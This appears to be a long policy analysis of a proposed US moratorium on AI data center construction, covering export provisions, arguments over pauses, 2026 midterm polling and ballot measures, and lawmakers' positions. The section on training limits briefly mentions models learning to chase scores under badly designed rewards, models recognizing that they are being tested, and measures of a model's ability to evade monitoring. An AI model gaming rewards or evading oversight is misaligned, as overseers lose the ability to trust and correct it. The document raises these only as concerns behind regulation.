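The sponsors intend the ban to pressure allies into passing comparable laws. An ally that did so could import American chips and build data centers, even if Congress had not passed its own laws and construction in the United States remained frozen. The first rich country to comply could attract a lot of the industry. The bill also doesn't say how similar a foreign law must be to count as "comparable," so a Commerce Secretary who disliked the ban could interpret the word generously.

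Leicht expects that Congress would be more likely to pass a domestic halt than an export ban, because a halt would be enough to satisfy voters who are angry at technology companies. He considers a domestic halt without an export ban the most dangerous version. In *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply on LessWrong, a supporter of a pause expects the national security establishment to oppose a halt limited to the United States, and the president to veto it or seek an international pause instead. Leicht doubts that officials could delay a popular halt for the months or years that negotiating an international pause would take.

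### AI safety writers and direct limits on training

People who worry most about AI causing a catastrophe disagree about whether a construction halt would help. The supporter of a pause who answered Leicht writes that some of them would gladly accept the slowdown from a data center moratorium "even if [it] lacks other pieces." On this view, a moratorium would buy time, while milder measures such as audits fall short because they don't settle what happens if an audit finds a system too dangerous to build. The same writer rejects the concern about which country leads, arguing that the race "probably ends in extinction" whoever is ahead.

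*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, another LessWrong post, takes the risk just as seriously but opposes the bill. Its author expects that even a year's freeze would delay frontier AI by only "a matter of months," which agrees with the simple formula above. The author would prefer a treaty banning superintelligence, verified by international monitoring of data centers. The post also warns that a moratorium would make later laws harder to pass by tying AI safety to complaints about water and energy that the author considers weak. The author concedes, however, that a pause of 6 to 12 months might leave some important decisions to a more competent administration.

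A common objection to pauses is "compute overhang", which Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* described in 2023. If developers stop training while hardware keeps improving, they can jump ahead when the pause ends. Under a construction halt, developers would instead keep improving their algorithms but be unable to add chips, and the jump would come when they applied the better algorithms to new data centers. Leicht thinks the present balance is fortunate because hardware shortages slow progress enough for people to respond to risks as they appear. His critic answers that the overhang matters little compared with the acceleration that will come when AI systems do the research without humans.

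Critics of the bill often prefer limits on training itself. Barnett (2025) explains in a paper for MIRI that governments could set a compute threshold above which developers must report a training run, accept monitoring or not proceed. This would not affect hospitals, weather centers or ordinary cloud companies, and would apply at existing data centers, where the Moratorium Act does not restrict training.

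Choosing the threshold is difficult, however. State law's threshold of 10^26 operations already misses most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and Anthropic has been asking for 10^25 instead since June. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimates, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with fewer than 10^25 in about 15 months.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. No company would cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan supports pacing but finds loss a poor basis for a limit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives his main example, in which a higher capability score means a stronger model:

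| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3, which gained much of its ability through reinforcement learning. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Four recent Claude models provide some preliminary evidence for this. Those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less in automated audits, but the largest was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another of Kaplan's concerns, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train.

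Kaplan would combine measures of a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check these measures. Amodei has separately proposed that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model in their own research. These limits address the danger more directly than a construction halt does, but inspectors could enforce them only with access to a company's internal records and unreleased models.

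A construction halt is much easier to verify than rules on AI training. Neighbors and anyone with satellite images can see whether work continues on a 120 MW campus, and a developer can't hide the campus by changing how it reports a training run. Supporters who distrust the companies have good reason to value this, although outsiders can see only the growth of computing capacity, not what the existing chips are training.

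## Whether the 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats a mandate

Supporters of a moratorium also argue that voters have already chosen one. In *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, written for the progressive media group More Perfect Union, Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026) wrote that candidates who backed state or national moratoriums "won at all levels of government." Mansoor (2026) likewise wrote in the Intercept article *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* that voters supported candidates and ballot measures that would block data centers.

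An election gives a party a mandate for a policy only if all of these are true:

1. Most voters held a view on the subject.
2. That view affected how they voted.
3. It was a view in favor of the policy, in this case a national halt on construction until Congress regulates AI.

Voters in 2026 clearly opposed data centers near their homes. That opposition probably changed some votes, though fewer than many headlines suggested. There is much less evidence that voters wanted a national halt.

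### The size of the victory

Democrats had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats by December 2, with three still undecided, according to Skinner (2026), in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*. In Minnesota's 1st District, the Democrat led the Republican incumbent by 324 votes during a recount, and two Louisiana districts will hold runoffs on December 12. ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) called the majority the largest since 1992 when the count stood at 258. Democrats had also won 54 Senate seats by November 6, according to Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*.

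The Democrats' victory was so broad that it is hard to credit to any one issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), which argues that data centers mattered a lot, concedes that Trump and his party were unpopular "on just about every dimension."

### What voters think of data centers nearby

Exit polls by NBC News and CBS News each found that 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community. In the CBS poll, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans were opposed (Lundry, *Data Center Doldrums*, 2026). In an October CNBC poll, 63 percent did not want an AI data center nearby and 13 percent supported one (Political Wire, *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash*, 2026). The other 24 percent took neither side, so some of the opposition in the exit polls may be mild.

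The opposition is also recent. Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* reports that Americans were divided a year earlier on whether they would accept a data center where they live. Opinion has changed quickly and could change again. When the Rainey Center, a policy research group, told voters that modern data centers recycle their water, support rose by a net 31 points. But those voters heard no opposing argument, so a real campaign would probably change fewer minds.

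#### The local ballot measures

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3, and the side that wanted to limit them won 40. In *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, written for the election-tracking site Ballotpedia, Bonatesta (2026) counts 27 approved measures that restricted or opposed data centers, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Voters defeated 13 measures that would have allowed or endorsed them. In Boulder City, Nevada, where residents had no say over the data center on federal land, voters refused to allow data centers in part of the Eldorado Valley.

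Ohio had 21 of the data center measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

Lundry, who built a separate tracker, counts 47 measures on the same day, of which the restricting side won 46. Most of the gap seems to be in Maine, where Lundry lists seven moratoriums and pauses and Ballotpedia lists three. Lundry's averages show how the vote varied with the question:

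| What the measure asked | Number | Average vote for the restricting side |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Approval of a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| A ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| A moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| A ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| A process rule that didn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| A financial guarantee from developers seeking a tax break | 1 | 87% |

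Slade and colleagues describe all 47 as "data center moratoriums," but at most seven were, all of them in Maine. Pingree therefore has some direct evidence of support for a pause in her state. None of these would have stopped construction outside the town that voted.

The 47 measures drew about 260,000 votes. If national turnout was close to the roughly 110 million of the last two midterms, that is about one vote in 400. Measures like these also tend to reach the ballot where people are already fighting over a project, so the places that voted weren't a random sample. In Wilmington, Ohio, for example, residents collected signatures to overturn the city council's rezoning of about 546 acres. About 80 percent of voters sided with them, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months before.

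The results show that the opposition crosses party lines. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, who saw little partisan difference in how the places that passed restrictions had voted. This supports McGovern's claim that Americans "from across the political spectrum" share his concern. But it also makes the Democratic victory harder to treat as proof of a mandate, because many of these voters chose Republicans for Congress on the same ballot.

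### Whether the issue moved votes

Lundry reports that in NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were crucial or a major factor in their choice of candidate for Congress. But in an NBC poll in October, only 3 percent named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. After the election, Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, reported that AI was "the bottom option at one percent" when his firm asked what had driven people's votes.

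An experiment by the survey firm TrueDot.ai explains much of this gap. The firm surveyed 1,952 registered voters nationally on October 29 and split them at random into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some." It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only the 33 percent who said yes how much. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number, but that can't explain a difference between two random halves of the same sample.

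| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, first half | Data centers influenced the vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, second half | Data centers influenced the vote, after a yes-or-no question | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were "crucial" | About 25% |
| NBC, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |
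| TrueDot, whole sample | Most important issue in the vote | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove the vote | 1% |

NBC's 56 percent is almost the same as the figure from TrueDot's direct question. If NBC had asked a yes-or-no question first, its figure might also have been about a third. Voters in NBC's poll also rated many other issues as crucial or major factors, with higher shares for government corruption (90 percent), the cost of living (89 percent), the war in Iran (74 percent) and immigration enforcement (73 percent).

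Very few voters chose data centers when they had to pick one issue. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters ranked the economy first and about three in ten chose the state of democracy.

A small group of voters can still decide a close race. If 3 percent of voters choose a candidate based only on data centers, and half of them switch from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin moves by 3 points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. The real effect was probably smaller, since Democrats are the most opposed to data centers and many of the voters who cared most would have voted Democratic anyway. Most Republicans who opposed data centers stayed with their party, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

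Some evidence suggests that the issue favored Democrats in competitive races. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that a Hart Research exit poll, released by the advocacy group Climate Power, gave the party a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. But the Rainey Center found that voters generally trusted the two parties equally on data centers, at 38 percent each. An advantage on an issue also doesn't show how many people chose a candidate because of it.

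Voters may also have been thinking of data centers when they told pollsters that the cost of living came first. Reason makes this argument, and Lundry similarly thinks that people can vote against a data center they expect to raise their power bill, whereas they can't vote against grocery prices. In University of Houston polling, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their power bill. This makes it more plausible that the issue affected votes, but it also suggests that what many of those voters wanted was lower bills.

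#### The incumbents who lost

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), published the day after the election, made the most direct attempt to connect data centers with the results. The magazine had rated every sitting member of Congress on AI policy from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), based on their votes and public statements. The article found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication were boosters, as were two of the five defeated Republican senators. It gives the Senate share as 60 percent, but two of five is 40 percent. It concluded that the lawmakers most in favor of accelerating AI were the most likely to lose.

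The numbers don't establish this because they give the share of losers who were boosters, not the share of boosters who lost. If 87 of 100 House Republicans in competitive seats were boosters, and 15 of the 100 lost purely by chance, about 13 of the losers would be boosters, which is what Newsweek found. Showing that a booster's record lost the member votes would require comparing boosters with skeptics from the same party in similarly competitive seats, including the members who won.

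Party is an obvious alternative explanation. On data centers, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on Newsweek's scale and Democrats averaged 1.97, so any bad year for Republicans would remove many boosters from Congress. The scorecard also covers safety, jobs, regulation and national security, so a member could earn a high overall score for reasons unrelated to data centers.

However, Reason mentions that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. This comparison is similarly flawed because campaigns buy the most advertising in close races, while Democrats in safe seats win easily without it. Reason suggests another explanation, that Democrats found it hard to stand out because Republicans had turned against data centers too. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) observed in August that candidates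 in both parties were increasingly running ads against data centers.

#### Four campaigns

Lawrence's win in Michigan's 7th District is good evidence for supporters of the bill, since he campaigned against data centers, called for a federal moratorium and beat an incumbent. But the seat was already close. Democrat Elissa Slotkin held it until January 2025, and Tom Barrett won it in 2024 by less than four points. In a year when Democrats flipped dozens of Republican districts, another Democrat might well have beaten Barrett without mentioning data centers. Barrett had also cosponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, so both candidates offered a response to data centers, and the result doesn't show how many people voted for Lawrence because his was stricter. His win does show that a candidate can support a moratorium and win a swing district, at least in a very good year for the party.

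Hamawy's win is weaker evidence because Democrats have held New Jersey's 12th District since 1999 and would have expected to keep it whatever their candidate said about AI.

In the Ohio Senate race, Democrat Sherrod Brown attacked data centers without proposing to stop them. He beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after running ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio." In August, a memo from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee had reportedly described the issue as an anchor around Husted's neck. In one ad, Brown accused Husted of giving $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. That complaint is about subsidies, which a state could end. Husted had sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which Senate Democrats blocked after their leader called it "toothless," Edwards reported.

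In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new data centers, a promise closer to what McGovern and Pingree want. But Abbott had grown more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, according to Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic campaigns whom Mills quotes. Hinojosa's promise also applied only to Texas.

### Whether voters chose a national halt

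In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters were less opposed to data centers farther from home. Sixty-five percent opposed them in their own town, and 52 percent in the state. Voters split 40 to 40 on data centers in the country as a whole, which is what a national moratorium would cover. Some people who dislike data centers would still not want the government to forbid them.

The best poll for supporters is an October survey by Bowling Green State University in Ohio, which has more than 200 operating data centers. It found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction. That large a majority suggests that many people would accept a general halt as well as restrictions on individual sites. But a "temporary" ban is easy to support, and a pollster asking about the Moratorium Act itself would have to mention that its halt has no end date.

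National polling shows majority support for rules on cost and local benefits. The Rainey Center found that 61 percent of voters wanted Congress to turn technology companies' voluntary pledge into binding law, while 15 percent thought the pledge was enough. Two-thirds supported requiring developers to sign community benefits agreements before construction starts. These contracts promise specific benefits to a locality. Respondents were not asked to choose between these rules and a moratorium, and a voter could favor both.

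Responses to one of the center's questions were more favorable to a moratorium. Forty-eight percent said the country should put local concerns about electricity and water first even if companies built more data centers overseas, while 28 percent preferred to make domestic construction easier. A plurality was therefore willing to accept more construction overseas, one of the main drawbacks that opponents of a moratorium warn about.

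There is less support for the bill's central condition, which ties construction to the regulation of AI. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, 23 percent chose higher electricity bills and 15 percent chose harms from AI. CNBC asked a question close to the bill's premise, whether companies should keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, almost 55 percent said companies should continue and 27 percent favored a pause. Yet 40 percent of the same group opposed a data center within 10 miles of home, while 29 percent supported one. MAGA supporters are not typical of all voters, but their answers suggest that people can oppose a nearby data center and still want AI development to continue.

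The winning candidates were similarly divided. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites a count by the research project Data Center Watch of 34 winning candidates for governor, of whom 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions but only 12 supported bans or moratoriums. One winner, Wisconsin Democrat David Crowley, had opposed any moratorium but endorsed one under pressure from his Republican opponent. After the election, the measures he described to the Associated Press were disclosure of water and energy use, community support for projects and protection for ratepayers.

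Mamo was wary of treating the local votes as a national mandate. Some parts of the country want the economic development, he said, and "I don't think banning America from building these things is a good idea." Democrats can fairly claim public support for binding rules on who pays and for giving towns a say. Supporters of the Moratorium Act still have to persuade many of the same voters that construction should stop everywhere until Congress regulates AI.

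### Cities that acted after the vote

Local governments kept tightening their rules in the week after the election, though most had started earlier. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) describes four cities, of which only Boise, Idaho, adopted a new moratorium. Its mayor proposed the moratorium, which covers "mega data centers," three days after the election, and it took effect on November 10. Boise had no applications for such projects, so the moratorium did not stop any that were already planned.

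Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5 to 0 to extend an existing pause until June 30, 2027. Marshalltown, Iowa, was still debating zoning rules it began writing during a pause adopted in August. In Memphis, where xAI has its data centers, the city council split 6 to 6 on an 18-month moratorium, then approved a 135-day one by 7 to 5 on October 20. Residents of Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on data centers in December.

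## Who supports and who opposes the call

The press conference on November 17 drew little direct response from the people who could pass or block a moratorium. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become speaker of the House in January, does not appear to have said anything new about the idea since the election, and the White House does not appear to have replied to the four lawmakers. Most of the positions on record therefore predate the call.

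### The weeks after the press conference

Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was still firmly opposed to a pause after the election, *Daily on Energy* reported on November 18 (Patteson and Merino 2026). He had opposed one since June.

Two days later President Trump said, "We are going to fight very hard for the data centers." He was celebrating a Senate vote from the night before, not answering the House Democrats. The Senate had passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which speeds up federal permits for power lines, pipelines, and wind and solar farms. Symons (2026) quotes Trump's remark in *The BAAJA Data Center Trap*, an attack on the bill. Lawrence had hoped Congress would leave permitting until the new members arrived, but the House passed the bill 249 to 176 on December 1. Trump signed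 it on December 3, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law*.

Most of BAAJA concerns energy projects, but Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls it "very much a data center bill," because a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to opening new AI sites. Forty-six House Democrats voted for it. Only ten, counting Ocasio-Cortez, had signed on to the Moratorium Act when she introduced it in June. The comparison is rough, since a Democrat could support BAAJA for the new transmission lines that wind and solar farms need. Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, the Democratic senators who negotiated it, defended it on those grounds. Still, the 46 members accepted faster data center construction as part of the deal, two weeks after McGovern and Pingree had asked Congress to stop it.

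Jeffries came out against BAAJA on November 30. Inquisitr's *House votes 213-210 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill* (2026) reports that he objected that the bill went too far in rolling back environmental laws, cut the time for suing over a project from five years to 150 days, and could undermine the sovereignty of Indian tribes. Someone with these objections could still want data centers built, so his opposition is weak evidence of how he would vote on a moratorium.

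The law also changes the argument about electricity bills, because data centers that connect to the grid now have to pay for their own power and the upgrades they need. The White House called this "the single most powerful accountability measure imposed upon data centers in American history." *Republicans Pass BAAJA Energy ‘Reform’ Bill* (Doktor Zoom, 2026) quotes the news site Heatmap, which similarly judged the rules the toughest electricity policies that federal law has ever placed on any energy user. Full payment was only a proposal when Pallone and others complained of voluntary pledges. How much the rules help ratepayers will depend on enforcement, and they can't stop data centers from raising the hourly price of power.

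The law did not satisfy opponents of data centers. Abigail Dillen, president of Earthjustice Action, said that it "fast-tracks all kinds of projects that should never be built," including data centers. According to Symons, Oregon's two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, had tried to amend the bill to keep data centers off public land. The bill's sponsors blocked all amendments, so the Senate did not vote on this limit, which is much narrower than a moratorium.

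Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, announced a moratorium on approving data center projects in September, during his reelection campaign. The campaign website of his opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it "a scam" that he would probably end right after the election. Abbott lost, and Hawking (2026), in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*, reported on November 27 that the state had lifted the moratorium. Hinojosa takes office in January and has promised a new moratorium that would last until the legislature can pass protections.

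### Democrats who would regulate first

The party's leaders in Congress want data centers to pay more, and neither has endorsed a halt. When Pallone called for a national moratorium in June, Jeffries told Politico that he and Pallone had not discussed it. "That's certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment," he said, which left him room to change his mind. Siegel and Portuondo describe the interview as an effort by Jeffries to distance himself from the idea.

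By early September Jeffries was criticizing data centers more sharply, but his policy was no more specific. NOTUS's *A Democratic Reckoning on Data Centers Is Coming* reports that he attacked two House Republicans in competitive districts, David Valadao of California and Mike Lawler of New York, for voting to "unleash data centers on the American people." He said that Americans wanted "some restraint" so that electricity and water bills would not keep soaring. He did not say what form the restraint should take, and his office declined to explain his position to NOTUS. Valadao's Democratic challenger had endorsed a one-year pause in the district, so Jeffries had reason not to rule out a policy that some Democratic candidates were running on.

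Chuck Schumer of New York, who leads the Senate Democrats, was more definite. He told union leaders on July 14 that his caucus wanted data centers to cover their share of the costs and be good for the places that host them, "but we have not said, 'Don't build data centers'" (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). When Senate Democrats later blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act, Schumer complained that the bill was "toothless." Together, the two statements amount to a demand for binding cost rules without a stop to construction.

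Among senior Democrats, Kathy Castor of Florida has rejected a moratorium most plainly. She is the top Democrat on the House subcommittee that handles energy and cosponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act. "I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now,'" she said. She added that she understood why Pallone disagreed, because local governments in New Jersey kept sending him resolutions against AI data centers.

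Some Democrats object more strongly, including Senators John Fetterman and Maria Cantwell. Fetterman fears that the United States would lose its lead in AI to China, and Cantwell dismissed the idea when campaigners first proposed it.

Several Democratic governors also prefer rules to a halt. Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey, a moderate who used to serve in the House, has announced what she calls guardrails to control costs, and Virginia's governor has announced a similar framework. Tim Profeta, who works on energy policy at Duke University, explained the reasoning to Edwards. He called the investment that AI is driving "a once-in-a-generation moment" and said that, "done right," it could pay for clean energy and a stronger grid. On this view, a halt would turn that money away. Profeta would not be surprised, though, if new Democratic leaders paused development while they worked out the rules.

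Governor Kathy Hochul did roughly that in New York. She and Sherrill, governors of neighboring states and members of the same party, responded to many of the same complaints, Hochul with a pause and Sherrill with guardrails.

### Progressives and campaigners who would halt first

Sanders argued that a moratorium would give Congress time "to understand the risks" and "to protect working families," The Washington Times (2026) reported on April 1. After the midterms, he wrote that a majority of Americans wanted a moratorium. "No more excuses, Democrats must deliver," he added, according to Newsweek.

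Ocasio-Cortez has put more weight on consent. In September she told NOTUS that people wanted a moratorium or a pause "so that there's actual consent in these communities on what is built." A law giving towns a veto would meet that demand. Her bill includes a community veto, but it also sets many other conditions for ending the halt. She may have been describing what voters want rather than everything she wants.

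McGovern had made a more modest request before the press conference, telling NOTUS that members should "at least" get to vote on a national moratorium because it was important to go on the record. A recorded vote would help the campaign even if the bill failed, since activists could press the Democrats who had voted no. That might also be one reason for the party's leaders to avoid a vote.

Not every progressive has signed on. Becca Balint, who represents Sanders's home state of Vermont in the House, had not taken a position by September. She spoke of "competing interests" within the party. She said voters were telling lawmakers "we need to take a beat," but that any plan had to be thoughtful.

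Outside Congress, Food & Water Watch has led the campaign since its letter of December 2025. About 230 environmental groups joined, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, but Davidson noted that the more center-left environmental organizations did not. Mitch Jones, Food & Water Watch's director of policy and litigation, said the groups most willing to sign were those working directly with communities fighting data center projects. They preferred a joint national campaign to fighting each project separately.

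Food & Water Watch wants a halt before rules are written mainly because data centers are being built so quickly. It argues in *Trump’s Latest Attack on Communities Facing Data Centers* that people see data centers "charging forward faster than rules to protect their communities." If that continues, companies will have built most of the sites before the rules arrive. Food & Water Watch, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth therefore urged lawmakers in June to vote against the Ratepayer Protection Act, which most Democrats regarded as a good first step. Their opposition had almost no effect in the House, where only three members voted no.

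Jones also told NOTUS that if the party's leaders tried "some sort of squishy or milquetoast policy," their base would turn on them at once. Democrats won in the midterms with candidates on both sides of the question, so the results did not test his claim.

Other organizations backing the Moratorium Act have broader political aims. Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the "Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act"* includes a letter to Congress supporting campaigns for the bill by Demand Progress, People Power United, the National Campaign for Justice and the Democracy for America Advocacy Fund. The Democratic Socialists of America and the NAACP have also rallied opposition to data centers, according to the Daily Herald, but this does not necessarily mean they endorse the bill. The NAACP's best-known effort, its lawsuit against xAI, is about permits for gas turbines.

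### Guthrie and the Republican majority

Guthrie accepts that data centers can raise costs for other customers, but he opposes a moratorium. His committee's bill on the subject passed the House almost unanimously, and his Kentucky district is one of the country's data center battlegrounds (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026, *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home*). In June his spokesperson called a moratorium "not the answer" and said it risked slowing innovation the United States needs to compete with China (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*). In a press release the same month, he said that winning "the race to AI dominance" meant "expeditiously building the power infrastructure" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2026, *Chairman Guthrie, Chairman Latta, and Rep. Evans on the Introduction*).

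Gabe Evans of Colorado, who sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act with Castor, said AI is toothpaste that "is not going back in the tube," so the only question was whether America would lead or "cede ground to the Chinese." But he also said ratepayers should not bear the cost. Senator Katie Britt of Alabama similarly wanted Congress to turn the technology companies' voluntary pledge on power costs into law (Everett 2026, *Britt*).

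Other Republicans saw less need for any federal law. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota said in June that recent action by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission gave everyone "a little bit of a breather." Mike Lee of Utah, who chairs the Senate energy committee, said data center legislation was not a priority for him at the time.

Conservative critics also argue that a halt avoids the real problem, a shortage of electricity. *House Republicans just fell for the Left's AI trap* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, accuses Democrats of refusing to produce more power, modernize the grid or set predictable rules, and summarizes their answer as "Just stop building." This is unfair to Democrats such as Castor and Schumer, but it is a reasonable criticism of a bill that would stop construction even where the grid has spare power.

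### Hawley's moratorium

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is the main exception in his party. In a post on X the week before the press conference, he called for a federal moratorium on data centers. *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (Merino, 2026) identified him as the first Republican senator to do so. In June he had said that "there shouldn't be any more data center development" until Congress passed the Ratepayer Protection Act.

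His version would last until Congress passes "a bill of rights giving taxpayers guarantees of no rate increases," a spokesperson said, according to a copy of Merino's article on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*. In principle, that makes it much easier to end than the moratorium in the Moratorium Act, because Congress would need only one law on electricity rates and would not have to approve AI models, share the industry's wealth or protect jobs. In practice, rates rise for many reasons, so guaranteeing no increases is harder than requiring data centers to pay their own way. BAAJA's payment rules would probably not satisfy the condition as his spokesperson stated it.

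Hawley put the moratorium on a list of priorities for the Republicans' last weeks in the Senate majority, along with defunding Planned Parenthood, suspending the gas tax, funding rural hospitals and passing the SAVE America Act, an election bill. Few Democrats who support a moratorium would have voted for that package.

No other senator seems to have joined him. Newsweek named five possible allies, and their records show how far each was from his position:

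- Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums, which is not a commitment to a national one.
- Jon Husted, the Ohio Republican who lost his seat, sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act in the Senate.
- Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote the GRID Act with Hawley but had not called for a full moratorium.
- Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, supported a moratorium in his own state after he met residents near a proposed OpenAI data center in August.
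- Sanders wants a national moratorium, but on the terms of his own bill.

Conservative activists are more sympathetic to Hawley. Kevin Roberts, the president of the Heritage Foundation, told a meeting after the election that Republicans had made an "underappreciated mistake" on data centers and let the left take the issue from them, according to Symons. He objected to technology companies that think they can "jam down our throats whatever the hell they want." Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, reportedly spends three-quarters of his time fighting data centers and AI. Former congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene has also broken with Trump over the issue. Their complaint about the power of a few companies is close to McGovern's about "big tech oligarchs," though Roberts was talking about how Republicans could win the issue back from Democrats.

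### The White House

The administration wants to build faster and make companies pay for the power. In March, it sent Congress a framework that called for quicker permits. Technology companies pledged that month to supply their own power. Trump said of them, "They need some PR help," because people thought that a new data center would raise power prices, Daly reported. He urged Congress to legislate on the subject, but a week later Republicans had not agreed on a plan (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026, *Republicans split on how to legislate on data centers*).

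In July Trump expanded the pledge. PBS reported that nearly 200 more utilities, developers, governors and others had joined, and that the White House expected it to cover 80 percent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. Trump predicted that family electricity bills would "actually come down" because companies would put their leftover power into the grid. He also said he would have signed the Ratepayer Protection Act. By the time he signed BAAJA in December, his administration had moved from voluntary promises to a legal requirement.

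Trump has consistently opposed pauses on data centers. *Trump criticises New York's data centre ban amid AI boom* (Combs, 2026) reports that the day after Hochul signed New York's pause, he wrote that the state "should change its policy, immediately," or the country would lose data centers to China. At the end of August he wrote that a community's only reason to refuse data centers would be wanting to end up "backwards and poor." In the same post, which the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don't build data centers will be 'backwards'* reproduces, he argued that places that accepted them would have jobs and far lower taxes. He added that China "could not be happier" with the opposition.

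Trump argues that China would benefit from a halt, which could be true even if every opponent in Michigan or Maine is sincere. He does not claim that China created that opposition. When Guthrie's committee warned in June that China was behind a campaign against American data centers, Trump rejected the claim the same day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US* (2026).

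### Companies, investors and unions

The industry's positions on record predate the press conference and mostly concern rules on cost. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, denies that data centers are to blame for higher electricity prices, but it said in June that it "supports the approach taken by the Ratepayer Protection Act." Google and Microsoft also endorsed the bill, which left the final decision to the states. Companies that can afford to pay for substations have good reason to accept a rule on cost if it makes a moratorium less likely.

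Staff for Pallone, the Democrat most likely to regulate AI data centers, also met with Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and SpaceXAI to ask about their energy use, environmental effects and dealings with local communities. Pallone told Siegel in July that most of the companies had provided a lot of information but that SpaceXAI, which runs the Memphis sites, had not. This cooperation fits the industry's preference for negotiating rules, but it doesn't show that a company would accept strict limits.

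The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, focused on permits. Brendan Bechtel, who leads its work on regulation and runs a large construction firm, said BAAJA "marks a turning point in America's ability to build essential infrastructure faster."

Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) describes a campaign by Trump and AI investors to defend data centers. One advocate says special electricity rates for very large customers can protect everyone else. He argues that gas, renewables and batteries can meet the demand for electricity now, and that data centers will eventually move toward solar power and storage. He cites Quincy, Washington, as a town that gained, with data centers making up more than half of the local property tax base. His arguments address complaints about the buildings but not the demand that Congress regulate AI before more of them go up.

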